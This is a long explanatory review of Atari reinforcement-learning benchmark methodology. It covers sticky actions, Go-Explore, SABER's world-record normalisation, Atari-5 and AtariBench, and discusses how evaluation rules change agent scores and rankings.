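Random frame skips, which OpenAI had built into its Gym software, were the method closest to sticky actions. The objections to them are weaker because they also add randomness throughout the game without introducing unwanted moves. The main advantages of sticky actions are that an agent can choose a new action at any frame and that researchers don't have to use frame skipping.

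### The rest of the 2018 protocol

Besides sticky actions, Machado and colleagues recommended ending an episode only when the game is over, because a general agent shouldn't need game-specific information such as the number of lives left. They also recommended tuning agents on one set of games and testing them on another. In their own experiments, every agent could choose from all 18 joystick actions in every game, including actions that had no effect there.

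They proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. There is no separate test phase, so an agent has to play well while it is still learning. An agent that collapses late in training, as the Sarsa agent did in Centipede, gets a low score that reflects its final performance. The early checkpoints also help researchers who lack the resources for the full training run. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) estimated in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the full run takes about a week on one graphics processor for each game, or more than a year for the 61 games they used.

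Machado and colleagues published results for DQN and the Sarsa agent on 60 games under these rules as a baseline for others. After 10 million frames of training, DQN was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games, and by 100 million the two were about level. Training from 100 to 200 million frames brought a statistically clear improvement in only 18 games for DQN and 22 for the Sarsa agent.

DQN's new scores can be set beside the ones that made it famous:

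| Game | DQN as published in 2015 | DQN under the 2018 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401.2 | 35.1 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 15.1 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 824 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 1,486 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |

Machado and colleagues mention a decline for the two learning methods in only three games, Breakout, Gopher and Pong, but DQN's earlier published scores were also much higher in Space Invaders and Seaquest. Sticky actions can't explain those two gaps, because at 50 million frames DQN scored about the same in both games with and without them. The gaps must come mostly from the other differences, such as reporting the average score during training instead of the score of the best version found. The same algorithm can therefore lose more than half its score when only the evaluation rules change, and a reader comparing an old paper's figures with a new one's could easily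 mistake this for a difference between agents.

The protocol did not set a time limit for episodes. Machado and colleagues stopped every episode after five minutes of play but did not recommend this limit, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that most recent papers allowed 30 minutes. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit gives about six times the score.

### Game modes and open problems

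The new version of ALE also gave researchers access to the console's original switches, which let players choose variants of a game that may have different rules or harder opponents. Freeway has eight modes and two difficulty settings, for 16 combinations, while Montezuma's Revenge has only one. Machado and colleagues introduced the variants mainly for research on transfer, in which an agent uses what it learned in one game to learn another faster. Other researchers have since used them to test whether agents can cope with changes to a game.

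Transfer was one of five problems that they listed as still open. The others were:

- **Representation learning.** Agents that learn to interpret the screen for themselves needed tens of millions of frames to do so.
- **Planning with a learned model.** Agents could look ahead with the emulator's own copy of the game. The models that agents had learned for themselves built up errors as they predicted further ahead, and nobody had clearly shown successful planning with them.
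- **Exploration.** Agents still made little progress in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. In Pitfall, where an explorer runs through a jungle full of hazards, random moves mostly lose points, so many agents learned to stand still.
- **Off-policy learning.** This means learning about one way of playing from experience that the agent gathered while playing another way. The methods that worked best did so for reasons that theory could not fully explain.

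The list shows that the team thought the games still posed unsolved problems. Researchers have since made progress on some of these problems. MuZero planned with a learned model in 2019, and the first big advance on exploration came within a year of the revised protocol, from researchers who questioned one of its rules.

### Go-Explore and the dispute over randomness in training

Lehman, Clune and Stanley announced Go-Explore, a new method from Uber AI Labs, in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (November 2018). The best earlier average in Montezuma's Revenge was 11,347 points. Go-Explore averaged 35,410, and 469,209 when it also had information about the character's position, the room, the level and the keys it was carrying. They knew of no learning algorithm that had scored above zero in Pitfall when the game had any randomness. Go-Explore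 averaged more than 21,000 in Pitfall with similar information.

In the first of its two phases, Go-Explore builds an archive of places in the game. It shrinks each screen to a grey picture of 11 by 8 pixels and treats screens that shrink to the same picture as one place. It then picks a place from the archive, returns to it by reloading the saved emulator state, and presses buttons more or less at random for 100 steps. Whenever it reaches a new place, or finds a better way to reach an old one, it saves the moves that led there. This produces a long list of moves that, much like the Brute's, works only if the game runs identically every time.

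The second phase uses that list to train an agent that responds to the screen. Training begins near the end of the recorded run, with randomness switched on. Once the agent can match the recorded score from there, the starting point moves a little earlier, and this repeats until the agent can play from the beginning.

The team had at first used only random no-ops as the source of randomness, while the best earlier results came from tests with sticky actions. Irpan (2018), in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, objected to this comparison a day after the announcement. Lehman and colleagues replied that they had not known of the shift to sticky actions, and added new results in December. With "game information" meaning the extra facts about position, room and so on, the average scores were:

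| Randomness in phase two → in the test | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, with game information | Pitfall, with game information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ops → no-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | over 21,000 |
| No-ops → sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions → sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

Agents that had coped with random no-ops lost between 45% and 85% of their score when the controls became sticky. This supports the objection that no-ops are a weak test. Training with sticky actions in the second phase removed most of the loss in two of the three cases. That fits the view that sticky actions mainly expose agents that depend on exact timing, though the agent with game information in Montezuma's Revenge recovered only 60% of its original score.

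The larger dispute was about the first phase, which had no randomness in the controls and relied on reloading saved states. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) defended this. They expected most applications of reinforcement learning in the near future to train in a simulator, which can be deterministic and reload any state, because current agents need a great deal of practice and can do unsafe things while they learn. If the finished robot reliably finds survivors after a disaster, they argued, there is no principled reason to care whether its early training was deterministic. They accepted that some agents have to learn directly in the real world, where no one can remove the randomness, so they proposed two benchmarks, one with randomness only in the test and one with randomness in training as well.

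Irpan had two main objections. One was that the first phase might find solutions that fail once randomness is added. Irpan imagined an archery game in which a tiny target is worth 100 points and a wide one 50. Without wind, the best plan is to aim for the tiny target, but no amount of later training will make that plan work in a strong wind. The agent should have learned to aim for the wide target from the start.

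The team's later results give some evidence of this. In *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), the second phase matched or improved on the first phase's score in eight of 11 difficult games. But it kept only 57% of the score in Gravitar and about three quarters in Venture. So the problem Irpan described probably occurs in a minority of Atari games, where it lowers the score rather than causing complete failure.

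Irpan's other objection concerns the purpose of a benchmark. For chess or self-driving cars, people care about the result and will accept almost any means of reaching it. Nobody needs an agent that plays Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers use the game to find methods that will work elsewhere, so they deliberately avoid relying on features that other problems lack, such as the ability to reload a saved state. Toromanoff and colleagues took the same side and kept the same conditions in training and testing, because they considered this closer to realistic tasks.

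Before the dispute began, Machado and colleagues had proposed using sticky actions in training as well as evaluation, and taking the reported score from training itself. They noted that an agent could otherwise explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best strategy for the test. They called this an interesting problem but not the usual one in reinforcement learning, where an agent should keep improving as it learns. Go-Explore's first phase is an extreme case of what they described.

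The later paper by Ecoffet and colleagues tests a version of Go-Explore that never reloads a state. It trains a neural network to find its way back to each place, with randomness throughout. Given information about the game, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, far above the average human in both. The version that reloads states averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571. The main idea of Go-Explore therefore works under the stricter rule, but reloading produced about 18 times as many points in one game and five times as many in the other. Having two benchmarks is reasonable, as long as nobody ranks scores from one against scores from the other. For comparing general learning methods, the benchmark with randomness in training is the better default, because a method that succeeds there can also be used in a simulator, while the reverse may not be true.

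The best agents passed the average human within two years of the protocol's correction. With sticky actions in the test, the version of Go-Explore that reloads states beat the average human in all 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues regarded as unsolved or especially hard to explore. They counted the other 44 as solved by earlier algorithms. They dismissed Agent57's similar result because its developers had tested it under "easier, mostly deterministic conditions". The new rules made it possible to tell which high scores came from robust play, but they did not change the human reference that agents had to beat.

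### How far researchers follow the protocol now

Some recent papers follow the protocol closely. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025), co-written by Machado, who led the 2018 work, used sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and episodes that ended at game over on 57 games. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) used the same settings. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) used sticky actions and the full set of joystick actions, and took scores from the last tenth of training, but on only ten games.

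Other papers follow the 2018 procedure only in part. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) uses sticky actions on 57 games but runs for only ten million steps on each, compared with 50 million decisions in a standard run. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines sticky actions with random no-ops and an unusual frame skip of 16, which results from two pieces of software that each skip four frames. The agent therefore acts fewer than four times a second instead of 15. The paper discloses this, but its scores are still hard to compare with those of other papers. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only random no-ops, as DQN's developers did ten years earlier.

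*AtariBench* (2026), a test for models that work with both text and images, departs from the protocol by using fixed 30-second runs instead of ending at game over. The stated reason is that instructions in the prompt can change how cautiously a model plays, and so how long it survives, which made scores vary more from run to run under the game-over rule. This exception is sensible because these models are not learning the game over millions of frames.

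Software defaults probably explain much of the rest. Since version 0.11, ALE has registered two families of Atari games with Gymnasium, the library through which many researchers run them. One, called v5, follows the 2018 advice. The other, NoFrameskip-v4, is the most popular, according to the Farama Foundation. The foundation lists the probability of a repeated action as 0.25 in v5 and zero in NoFrameskip-v4, so researchers who pick the popular version get a deterministic game unless they change the setting. EnvPool, another library for running the games, also turns sticky actions off by default. Castro notes that most libraries, by default, offer only the joystick actions that have an effect in each game.

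The advice to tune on some games and test on others has fared worst. Castro reports that this has become less common and that researchers now usually present results on a single set of games. Many use only part of the full collection to save computing time, and they choose different parts. Castro found that the choice of games could dramatically change the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, a successor that combines six improvements to DQN and scored lower under the 2018 rules than its developers had first reported.

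## The view that the standard of success should be raised on the same games

The 2018 protocol made it harder to earn a high score by memorising moves, but a score of 100% still meant matching one games tester. A year later, Toromanoff and colleagues argued that this standard was far too low. They proposed SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning), which kept the games and most of the 2018 rules but set 100% at the human world record.

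### The human world record as 100%

Toromanoff and colleagues call the usual reference player a beginner, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) labels the same kind of reference score "professional-human". Both labels fit because the tester played games professionally but had only about two hours with each one, as Lin explains in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

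For a higher reference, Toromanoff and colleagues used world records from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps players' high scores, and found them for 58 of their 61 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the tester scored 6,952 points and the record was 290,090. On the usual human-normalised scale, the records have a median of about 4,400%, compared with about 200% for Rainbow, then the leading agent. An agent can therefore be twice as good as the tester and still be far below the best human players.

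The records also have a mean of about 99,300% on that scale, but this mean is not very informative because Video Pinball probably accounts for most of it. In that game, SABER's random player scored 15,721 points and the tester 17,668, so a lead of just 1,947 points over random play counts as 100%. The record of 89 million is therefore about 4.6 million percent.

SABER replaces the tester's score in the formula with the record:

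record-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (world record − random)

The other main change concerned the usual 30-minute limit on an episode. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, strong agents survive until the limit, so Rainbow and two other successors of DQN, Ape-X and IQN, had almost identical published scores. The small differences had nothing to do with the quality of the algorithms. A time limit caps scores in games that otherwise have no maximum, and agents reach the cap in more games as they improve. It also makes comparisons with world records unfair, since people set those over several hours.

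Simply removing the limit doesn't work either, because of faults in the emulator. Battle Zone sometimes gets stuck in a state where even 20 hours of random button presses neither score a point nor end the game. SABER therefore limits the time an agent may go without a reward:

| Rule | SABER's setting |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | 25% probability, in training and testing |
| End of an episode | Game over, with no information about lives |
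| Longest episode | No limit in practice (100 hours) |
| Longest time without a reward | Five minutes |
| Actions | All 18 |
| Reported score | Average of 100 consecutive training episodes, at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames |
| Meaning of 100% | The human world record |

A game that never ends has no final score, so the team counted it as 200% of the record when calculating the mean. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, played endlessly in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. A weakness of the rule is that a single endless episode can use more than a tenth of the usual training budget, since a hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames.

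### What the stricter test found

Toromanoff and colleagues first re-tested Rainbow under the 2018 rules, with the 30-minute limit that its developers had used. Its record-normalised median fell from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the gap of about 1.8 points between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The team was able to do only one run on most games, but on the 14 games with five runs, the median varied by only about 0.2 points between runs.

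Lifting the time limit raised Rainbow's median score only slightly, from 2.61% to 2.83% of the distance from random play to the record, but it raised the number of games in which Rainbow beat the record from one to three. Some of an agent's superhuman results therefore come from playing for longer. Rainbow-IQN's median was 3.13%, so in half the games it covered about 3% or less of that distance.

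The team also looked at how the agents played, and found several habits that kept their scores low:

- **Bowling.** Because training shrinks large rewards, a strike counts for no more than one pin. The agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.
- **River Raid.** Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. Agents shoot the containers and soon die.
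- **Bank Heist.** The agent discovered that a bonus reappears after a change of level, and it collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out.

Rainbow's published score in Bank Heist was 1,358 points, which is 182% on the usual scale but less than 2% of the record. The extra points in these games are worth some research effort because an agent has to overcome real weaknesses to earn them, and a reference as low as the tester's score hides those weaknesses.

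### Agent57, LBC and the records

In 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human tester in all 57 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) puts its training at 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years of continuous play. Agent57 matched or beat the human world record in only 18 games. On a scale where the record is 100%, its median score was about 44%, and its score in Montezuma's Revenge was below 1%.

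Fan proposed a benchmark based on the same idea as SABER. It fills in the missing records so that all 57 games have one, counts how many records an agent breaks, and limits training to 200 million frames. It also restores the 30-minute limit because, Fan argued, an agent may otherwise loop forever in games such as Kangaroo. SABER's five-minute rule stops only loops that earn no points. But SABER's rule is still fairer when the reference is a record, since Fan's limit gives an agent half an hour to match a score that took a person hours.

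In Fan's results, GDI-H³, an agent Fan had helped to develop, broke 22 records within the 200 million frames, leaving at least 35 unbroken. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) raised the count to 24 in *Learnable Behavior Control*, using an agent called LBC and one billion frames, about 193 days of play. LBC trains three policies and blends them, whereas Agent57 picks one policy at a time from its family of policies. For each episode, LBC chooses how much weight each policy gets and how randomly each one acts. Over time it favours the blends that scored well, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

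LBC broke more records than Agent57 with a hundredth of the training, but did worse than the tester in six games. One of them is Pitfall, where it averaged −1 point. In Bank Heist it scored 1,410, little more than Rainbow. MEME, a 2022 agent that also trained for one billion frames, scored 87,793 in Bank Heist, which is above the record. It beat the tester in all 57 games but broke only 16 records.

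Lin uses a version of the record-normalised mean that caps each score at 200%, so that a few huge results can't dominate. LBC reached 76.67% on this measure, and by July 2025 no agent had passed 80%. Agent57's scores from 2020 work out to 76.3%. The two leading agents are almost level and well below the 100% they would score by matching every record, so progress has stalled before the benchmark is saturated.

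The record standard has not replaced the human one. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reported that its agent, RL-D², scored a mean of 3,133% and a median of 409% against the human reference across 56 games. That median was well above those of the other agents compared but only about a fifth of Agent57's. R2D2 had a median of 132% in the same comparison, although it had beaten the human tester in 52 games in 2019, so these training runs were probably much shorter than the earlier ones.

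### How a new reference changes a ranking

Changing the reference cannot change which of two agents ranks higher within one game. Both scales subtract the random player's score and divide by a fixed number, so the agent with more points has the higher percentage on either, and the ratio between the two percentages stays the same. The change only affects whether an agent passes 100%, and therefore whether people call it superhuman.

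Averages across games are different, because the divisor changes by a different factor in each game. The record in Private Eye is about one and a half times the tester's score, while in Phoenix it is more than 550 times. Moving to the record scale barely shrinks an agent's percentage in Private Eye and shrinks its percentage in Phoenix enormously. The scores that Fan and colleagues list for Agent57 and LBC show the effect:

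| Agent and scale | Private Eye | Phoenix | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57, human-normalised | 114.6% | 14,002% | 7,058% |
| LBC, human-normalised | 21.7% | 15,418% | 7,720% |
| Agent57, record-normalised | 78.3% | 22.6% | 50.5% |
| LBC, record-normalised | 14.8% | 24.9% | 19.9% |

Agent57 scores higher than LBC in Private Eye and lower in Phoenix on both scales. But Agent57 has the higher mean only on the record scale. On the human scale, which compares scores with the tester's, LBC has the higher mean because its small lead in Phoenix outweighs Agent57's fivefold lead in Private Eye.

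The medians across all 57 games also change order between the two scales, this time in LBC's favour. Agent57 leads by 1,933% to 1,666% on the human scale, and LBC leads by about 65% to 44% on the record scale. Part of Agent57's lead on the human scale comes from its developers' choice to report the highest score reached during training. Fan and colleagues calculate that LBC's median would be 1,934%, almost the same as Agent57's, if they did the same.

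LBC's record-normalised median is also fragile because the median game is Surround, where scores run only from about −10 to 10 and LBC does worse than the tester.

Record normalisation reduces but does not remove the problem of one game dominating the mean. LBC's human-normalised score in James Bond is 227,638%, which contributes about 40% of its mean of 10,078%. Its record-normalised score in that game is 1,369%.

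### The two-hour budget

Another way to raise the standard is to cut the practice time. Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. That is a five-hundredth of the usual number of frames, and roughly the two hours of practice that the human tester had. The comparison with a person is more even than it was for Agent57, which had half a century of practice.

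The budget began with SimPLe, an agent that learned to predict a game's next images and practised partly inside those predictions. On average, it scored well below the tester. EfficientZero, which plans ahead with a learned model, later reached a mean of 194% and a median of about 110%, and beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games. Its score of 1,432% in Breakout contributed 55 of the 194 points in the mean. Because one game can raise the mean this much, researchers now often prefer the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. BBF, a 2023 agent that owed much of its gain to a larger neural network, scored about 104% on that measure.

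So within four years, agents went from scoring far below the tester to scoring about the same, with equal practice time. That is quick progress on a harder standard, but it doesn't show that agents now learn as people do. EfficientZero scored 809 points in Alien, where the tester scored 7,128, and the interquartile mean leaves out results like this because it averages only the middle half of scores. People also start with an advantage, because they already know to climb ladders and avoid skulls.

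Of the two stricter standards, the short budget tests how quickly an agent learns, and the records test how well it can eventually play. Applying both at once leaves almost no measurable performance, since EfficientZero's median on the record scale is below 1%.

Atari 100k is also easier in one respect because it leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Gravitar, Solaris and Venture, five of the seven games that researchers often group together as hard to explore. Researchers still work under its budget. *From Observations to Events* (2026) used it to compare new agents with DreamerV3 and other agents that learn a model of the game.

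### Doubts about the records

A world record is the best game any specialist has ever played, often over several hours, while an agent's reported score is usually an average, so comparing the two puts the agent at a disadvantage. An agent whose average equals the record is almost certainly a better player than the record holder, and one that averages half the record might still beat nearly everyone. The record is therefore a poor definition of human level, though it is useful for estimating how much scores could still improve.

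The record data are also uneven. Twin Galaxies had no record for Tennis or Double Dunk, and Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate others from reports of playing time or distance. This affects any count of broken records. Of the 24 that LBC is credited with breaking, four are ties, including a perfect 21–0 in Pong, and the Seaquest record fell by a single point, 1,000,000 to 999,999. Fan supplied the missing records for Tennis and Double Dunk, and the Enduro record is an estimate. Excluding these games leaves 16 clear cases. LBC also missed the Asterix record by a single point.

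In some games the record may be out of reach for technical reasons. When an agent reaches a million points in Asterix, the emulator sends a reward of minus one million and the score starts again. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. LBC's score in Video Pinball is 999,999, about 1% of the record of 89 million, and may reflect the score counter's limit more than the agent's play.

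LBC's developers also switched sticky actions off and relied on random no-ops, so its records don't meet the 2018 rules. Rainbow's median score fell by more than a third under those rules. Toromanoff and colleagues judged a published Atlantis score of 2.3 million almost certainly impossible within 30 minutes, yet LBC's developers report 3.8 million under a 30-minute limit. Either the earlier judgement was wrong or the two teams measured different things.

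The old reference has similar faults, though. DQN's published results give the tester 20,182 points in Seaquest, while the list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* gives 42,055 and cites the same 2015 work. DQN's score is 26% of human level by the first figure and 12% by the second. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses another list, in which the human scores 6,371 in Alien instead of 7,128. An agent with 7,000 points would be superhuman by that list and just short of human level by the usual one. Anyone who reports a normalised score, on either scale, should publish the raw points too.

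### The cost of a full run and the Atari-5 subset

Testing an agent on all the games is expensive, whichever reference score researchers choose. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, estimated that one run of Rainbow on 57 games would take 13,680 GPU hours and cost about $36,000 at standard cloud prices, and that Agent57 would cost about $110,000. Interruptible cloud machines would lower these costs to about $11,000 and $31,000. None of these estimates includes failed experiments or the search for good settings. Of 17 algorithms with complete results on a popular website that tracked benchmark scores, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind.

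Aitchison and colleagues wanted a standard subset of games to replace the ones that researchers pick for themselves, so they looked for the five games that best predict the median human-normalised score on all 57. They took the logarithms of published scores for 62 algorithms, so that games with huge scores would not dominate. They then fitted a weighted sum for every possible set of five games, nearly four million sets, and kept the one that best predicted the median for algorithms left out of the fit. That set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert.

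| Games used | Typical error in the estimated median |
|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 27.4% |
| The five games of Atari-5 | 10.4% |
| Ten games | 7.2% |
| The seven games of an early DQN paper | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game predicts the median score better than the seven that DQN's developers picked. The method works because many Atari games test similar things. Scores in Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, both games about eating dots in a maze, are more closely correlated than those of any other pair.

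An error of 10% is acceptable for telling a weak agent from a strong one, but it can reverse a close ranking. IQN's true median is 237% and Rainbow's is 227%, while Atari-5 estimates them at 215% and 225%. When Aitchison and colleagues applied the method to a later paper with four agents, it underestimated every median, by 19% on average. Because the errors were all in the same direction, the scores relative to Rainbow were off by only 7%, though one pair of agents changed places. Aitchison and colleagues advise comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

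Atari-5 reduces the computation needed to apply the old standard, but not the stricter one. Its weights predict the human-normalised median, so estimating the record-normalised median would require fitting new weights. It also poorly predicts an agent's performance in games that are hard to explore, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where LBC still scored below the human tester. Aitchison and colleagues recommend running those games separately whenever exploration matters.

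## The view that a saturated benchmark is still worth using

Counting broken world records keeps the Atari games useful for finding the strongest player. Pablo Samuel Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that was never the purpose. He concedes that the benchmark might have outlived its usefulness if the only goal were to play Atari games well. But researchers study these games to develop learning methods for other problems, and to apply a method elsewhere they need to know why it works and what makes it fail. A benchmark can help with that even after the best scores stop rising.

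Researchers can't yet reliably transfer reinforcement learning methods to new problems. They have used reinforcement learning to steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor, but most such successes, if not all, required a team of specialists. Castro thinks that researchers focus too much on showing that new agents score higher and too little on explaining how agents learn.

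### What the software decides

Researchers usually define a learning algorithm for a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a task that specifies the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of the next states. In theory, the algorithm applies to any task described this way. To run it on Atari, researchers have to decide what each of these five parts means in the games. Castro calls the difference between the mathematical definition and the program the formalism-implementation gap.

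| Part of the definition | Decision in the Atari software |
|---|---|
| States | How many frames to skip and how many pictures to stack |
| Actions | Whether to offer all 18 joystick actions or only those that have an effect |
| Starting state | How many no-ops to play first, usually up to 30 |
| Reward | Whether to cut every reward to between −1 and 1 |
| Next state | Whether losing a life ends the episode |

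Castro found that, besides frame skipping, frame stacking and the life-loss rule, the choice of actions can change DQN's scores a great deal. The reduced set for Phoenix, for example, has 8 actions instead of 18. Because software libraries such as CleanRL and Gymnasium have different defaults, two teams that both report DQN's score on Atari may have tested it on different problems.

The 2018 revision recommended one set of rules to address this confusion. Castro asks only that researchers state their rules and explain how those rules suit the question they are studying. Scores from different papers would remain hard to compare, but readers could at least see why the scores differ.

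Even the goal differs between the definition and the test. An agent usually learns to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t decisions in the future counts for γ^t of its value. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a point 100 decisions away (under seven seconds of play) counts for 0.37 of a point, and a point a minute away counts for about a ten-thousandth. The reported score counts every point in full. An agent can therefore do what its designers trained it to do and still score poorly in a game where the big rewards come late. Castro wants papers to report both the γ used in training and the one used in scoring.

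Averages across games hide further differences, so the ranking of DQN and Rainbow depends on the games chosen. Castro advises researchers to look at each game separately and ask which games a new method does better on, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gain holds when the settings change.

### SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow

The history of one Atari result shows how easily researchers can credit a new algorithm with an advantage that depends on a rival's settings. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, introduced SimPLe along with the budget of 100,000 decisions. (Castro gives the length of the standard run of 200 million frames as 38 hours of play, which should read 38 days.)

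SimPLe learns in a loop that it repeats 15 times. Each time, it plays the real game for 6,400 decisions and trains a neural network to predict the next picture and reward from the last four pictures and the chosen action. It then practises in the network's simulation of the game. Each practice run starts from a situation recorded in the real game and usually stops after 50 steps, because errors in the predictions accumulate. SimPLe takes about 15 million practice steps in all.

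Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, which learns from recorded experience without predicting any pictures. They had tuned Rainbow themselves, but for a million decisions, ten times the budget in the test. In more than half of the 26 games, Rainbow needed at least twice as much experience to reach SimPLe's score. In Freeway it needed more than ten times as much.

Three months later, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, retuned Rainbow for the short budget. They changed three things:

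- **Frequency of learning.** Rainbow normally learns from its records once every four decisions. They made it learn after every decision.
- **Waiting time.** Rainbow normally plays 20,000 decisions before it starts to learn, which is a fifth of the short budget. They cut this to 1,600.
- **Steps counted.** To judge an action, Rainbow normally adds up the rewards of the next three steps and relies on its own estimate for everything later. They raised this to 20 steps.

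The retuned agent matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It outscored SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games.

Van Hasselt and colleagues expected this because a record of past play works like a perfect model of the game, though only for situations the agent has already met. If an agent uses a learned model only to replay what happens next in those situations, the model can at best match the record, and its errors will make it worse than the record. They expected learned models to help more when an agent uses them to look ahead from its current position. This explanation is more useful than the score because it suggests when a learned model is worth building for tasks other than Atari.

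The retuned Rainbow's result against SimPLe was closer to a tie than to the clear win Castro describes. Van Hasselt and colleagues had compared it with the first version of SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved. Against the improved version, the retuned Rainbow won 13 games and lost 13. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports the same split for another retuned Rainbow, and also reports that SimPLe needs orders of magnitude more computation, with a full version taking more than three weeks to train. A tie is still far from the original claim that SimPLe was much more efficient in almost all games.

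### Which settings carry over

If settings that work well for one budget work badly for another, readers can't learn much about an algorithm from its score unless they know how its developers tuned it. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, including Castro, measured how common this problem is. They varied 12 settings, such as the learning rate and network size, in two agents designed for the short budget, one of which was the retuned Rainbow. They ran the variants five times on each of 26 games, with some training runs lasting 100,000 decisions and others 10 million, about 108,000 runs in total.

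For each setting, they ranked the values they had tried by final score, and then checked how far the ranks moved when the conditions changed:

instability of a setting = the average, over its values, of (highest rank − lowest rank) ÷ (number of values − 1)

Suppose a study tried three batch sizes (the number of recorded moves the agent learns from at a time). In short training the small size ranks first, the medium second and the large third, and in long training the order is reversed. The small and large sizes each move two places, the most possible, so each gets 1. The medium size gets 0, and the average is 0.67. If the order never changed, the average would be 0. Values whose score ranges overlap share a rank, so that luck isn't mistaken for a real change.

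Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which is unsurprising because the agents are closely related, but mostly did not carry over from short training to long. One of the least stable settings was a tiny constant in Adam, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights. It is there mainly to prevent division by a number close to zero, yet its best values differed between short and long training. Settings carried over worst from game to game. The ranking of batch sizes in Kangaroo, for example, could be the reverse of the ranking in Gopher.

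Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single group of settings will do well in every game, and they question the common practice of tuning on three to five games and then testing on all of them. Tuning on a few games won't find the best settings for the others, but it is a fairer test than tuning on every game, because anyone who applies the method to a new problem will also start with settings tuned for other problems.

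### How many runs a ranking needs

Luck is another reason to distrust small differences in score. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, estimated how many times researchers would have to repeat an experiment to rank algorithms reliably. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small, classic test problems and treated the results as the truth. Then they drew smaller samples from them to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded.

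With 100 runs per pairing, the 95% confidence interval for an algorithm's average performance was about 0.15 wide, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. With fewer runs, intervals calculated by a popular method often missed the true value more than 5% of the time. Finding the best of several similar algorithms could take hundreds or thousands of runs, but many highly cited papers have used one, three or five.

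Jordan and colleagues did not test Atari, and the number of runs needed depends on how much the algorithms differ in performance. But if Atari also needed 100 runs, evaluating Rainbow on 57 games would take about 1.4 million GPU hours and cost $3.6 million at the prices Aitchison and colleagues used for Atari-5.

Jordan and colleagues want researchers to rely less on rankings and more on "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 131 compared benchmark scores and only 51 included such an experiment.

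Their own example compares ways of exploring a small maze of four rooms by measuring how close each agent came to the right estimate of future reward at every position. Agents that restarted from rarely visited positions, an idea Go-Explore also uses, learned good behaviour across a larger part of the maze. The usual score, which counts only reward from the normal starting point, would not have shown this.

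Benchmarks keep a smaller role in this plan. Jordan and colleagues would use them to check that an idea from a small experiment still works in a larger and messier setting. Saturation matters much less here, since such a check doesn't have to separate the best systems from one another.

### Systems that find the games hard

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on which systems are tested. *AtariBench*, published in November 2026, tests models that work with both text and images on 20 of the games. The model receives instructions, the current image and a short history, and replies with up to ten actions. The game pauses while the model generates its reply, so slow replies don't put it at a disadvantage.

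The developers also tested agents that had each learned one game by reinforcement learning. These specialised agents were available for 16 of the 20 games and came first in 14 of them. The general models' main weakness was following movement. They correctly answered 61% to 100% of test questions about a single picture, such as how many fish are on the screen, but 47% to 74% of questions about which way something was moving.

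The games also separated the general models from one another. The developers ran three statistical checks on each game: whether the best model clearly beat random play, whether the strongest quarter of model configurations clearly beat the weakest quarter, and whether average scores differed by more than chance would explain. The scores passed at least two of these checks in 18 of the 20 games. The general models therefore still have plenty of room to improve on games that many researchers consider solved, although these results don't help rank the specialised agents.

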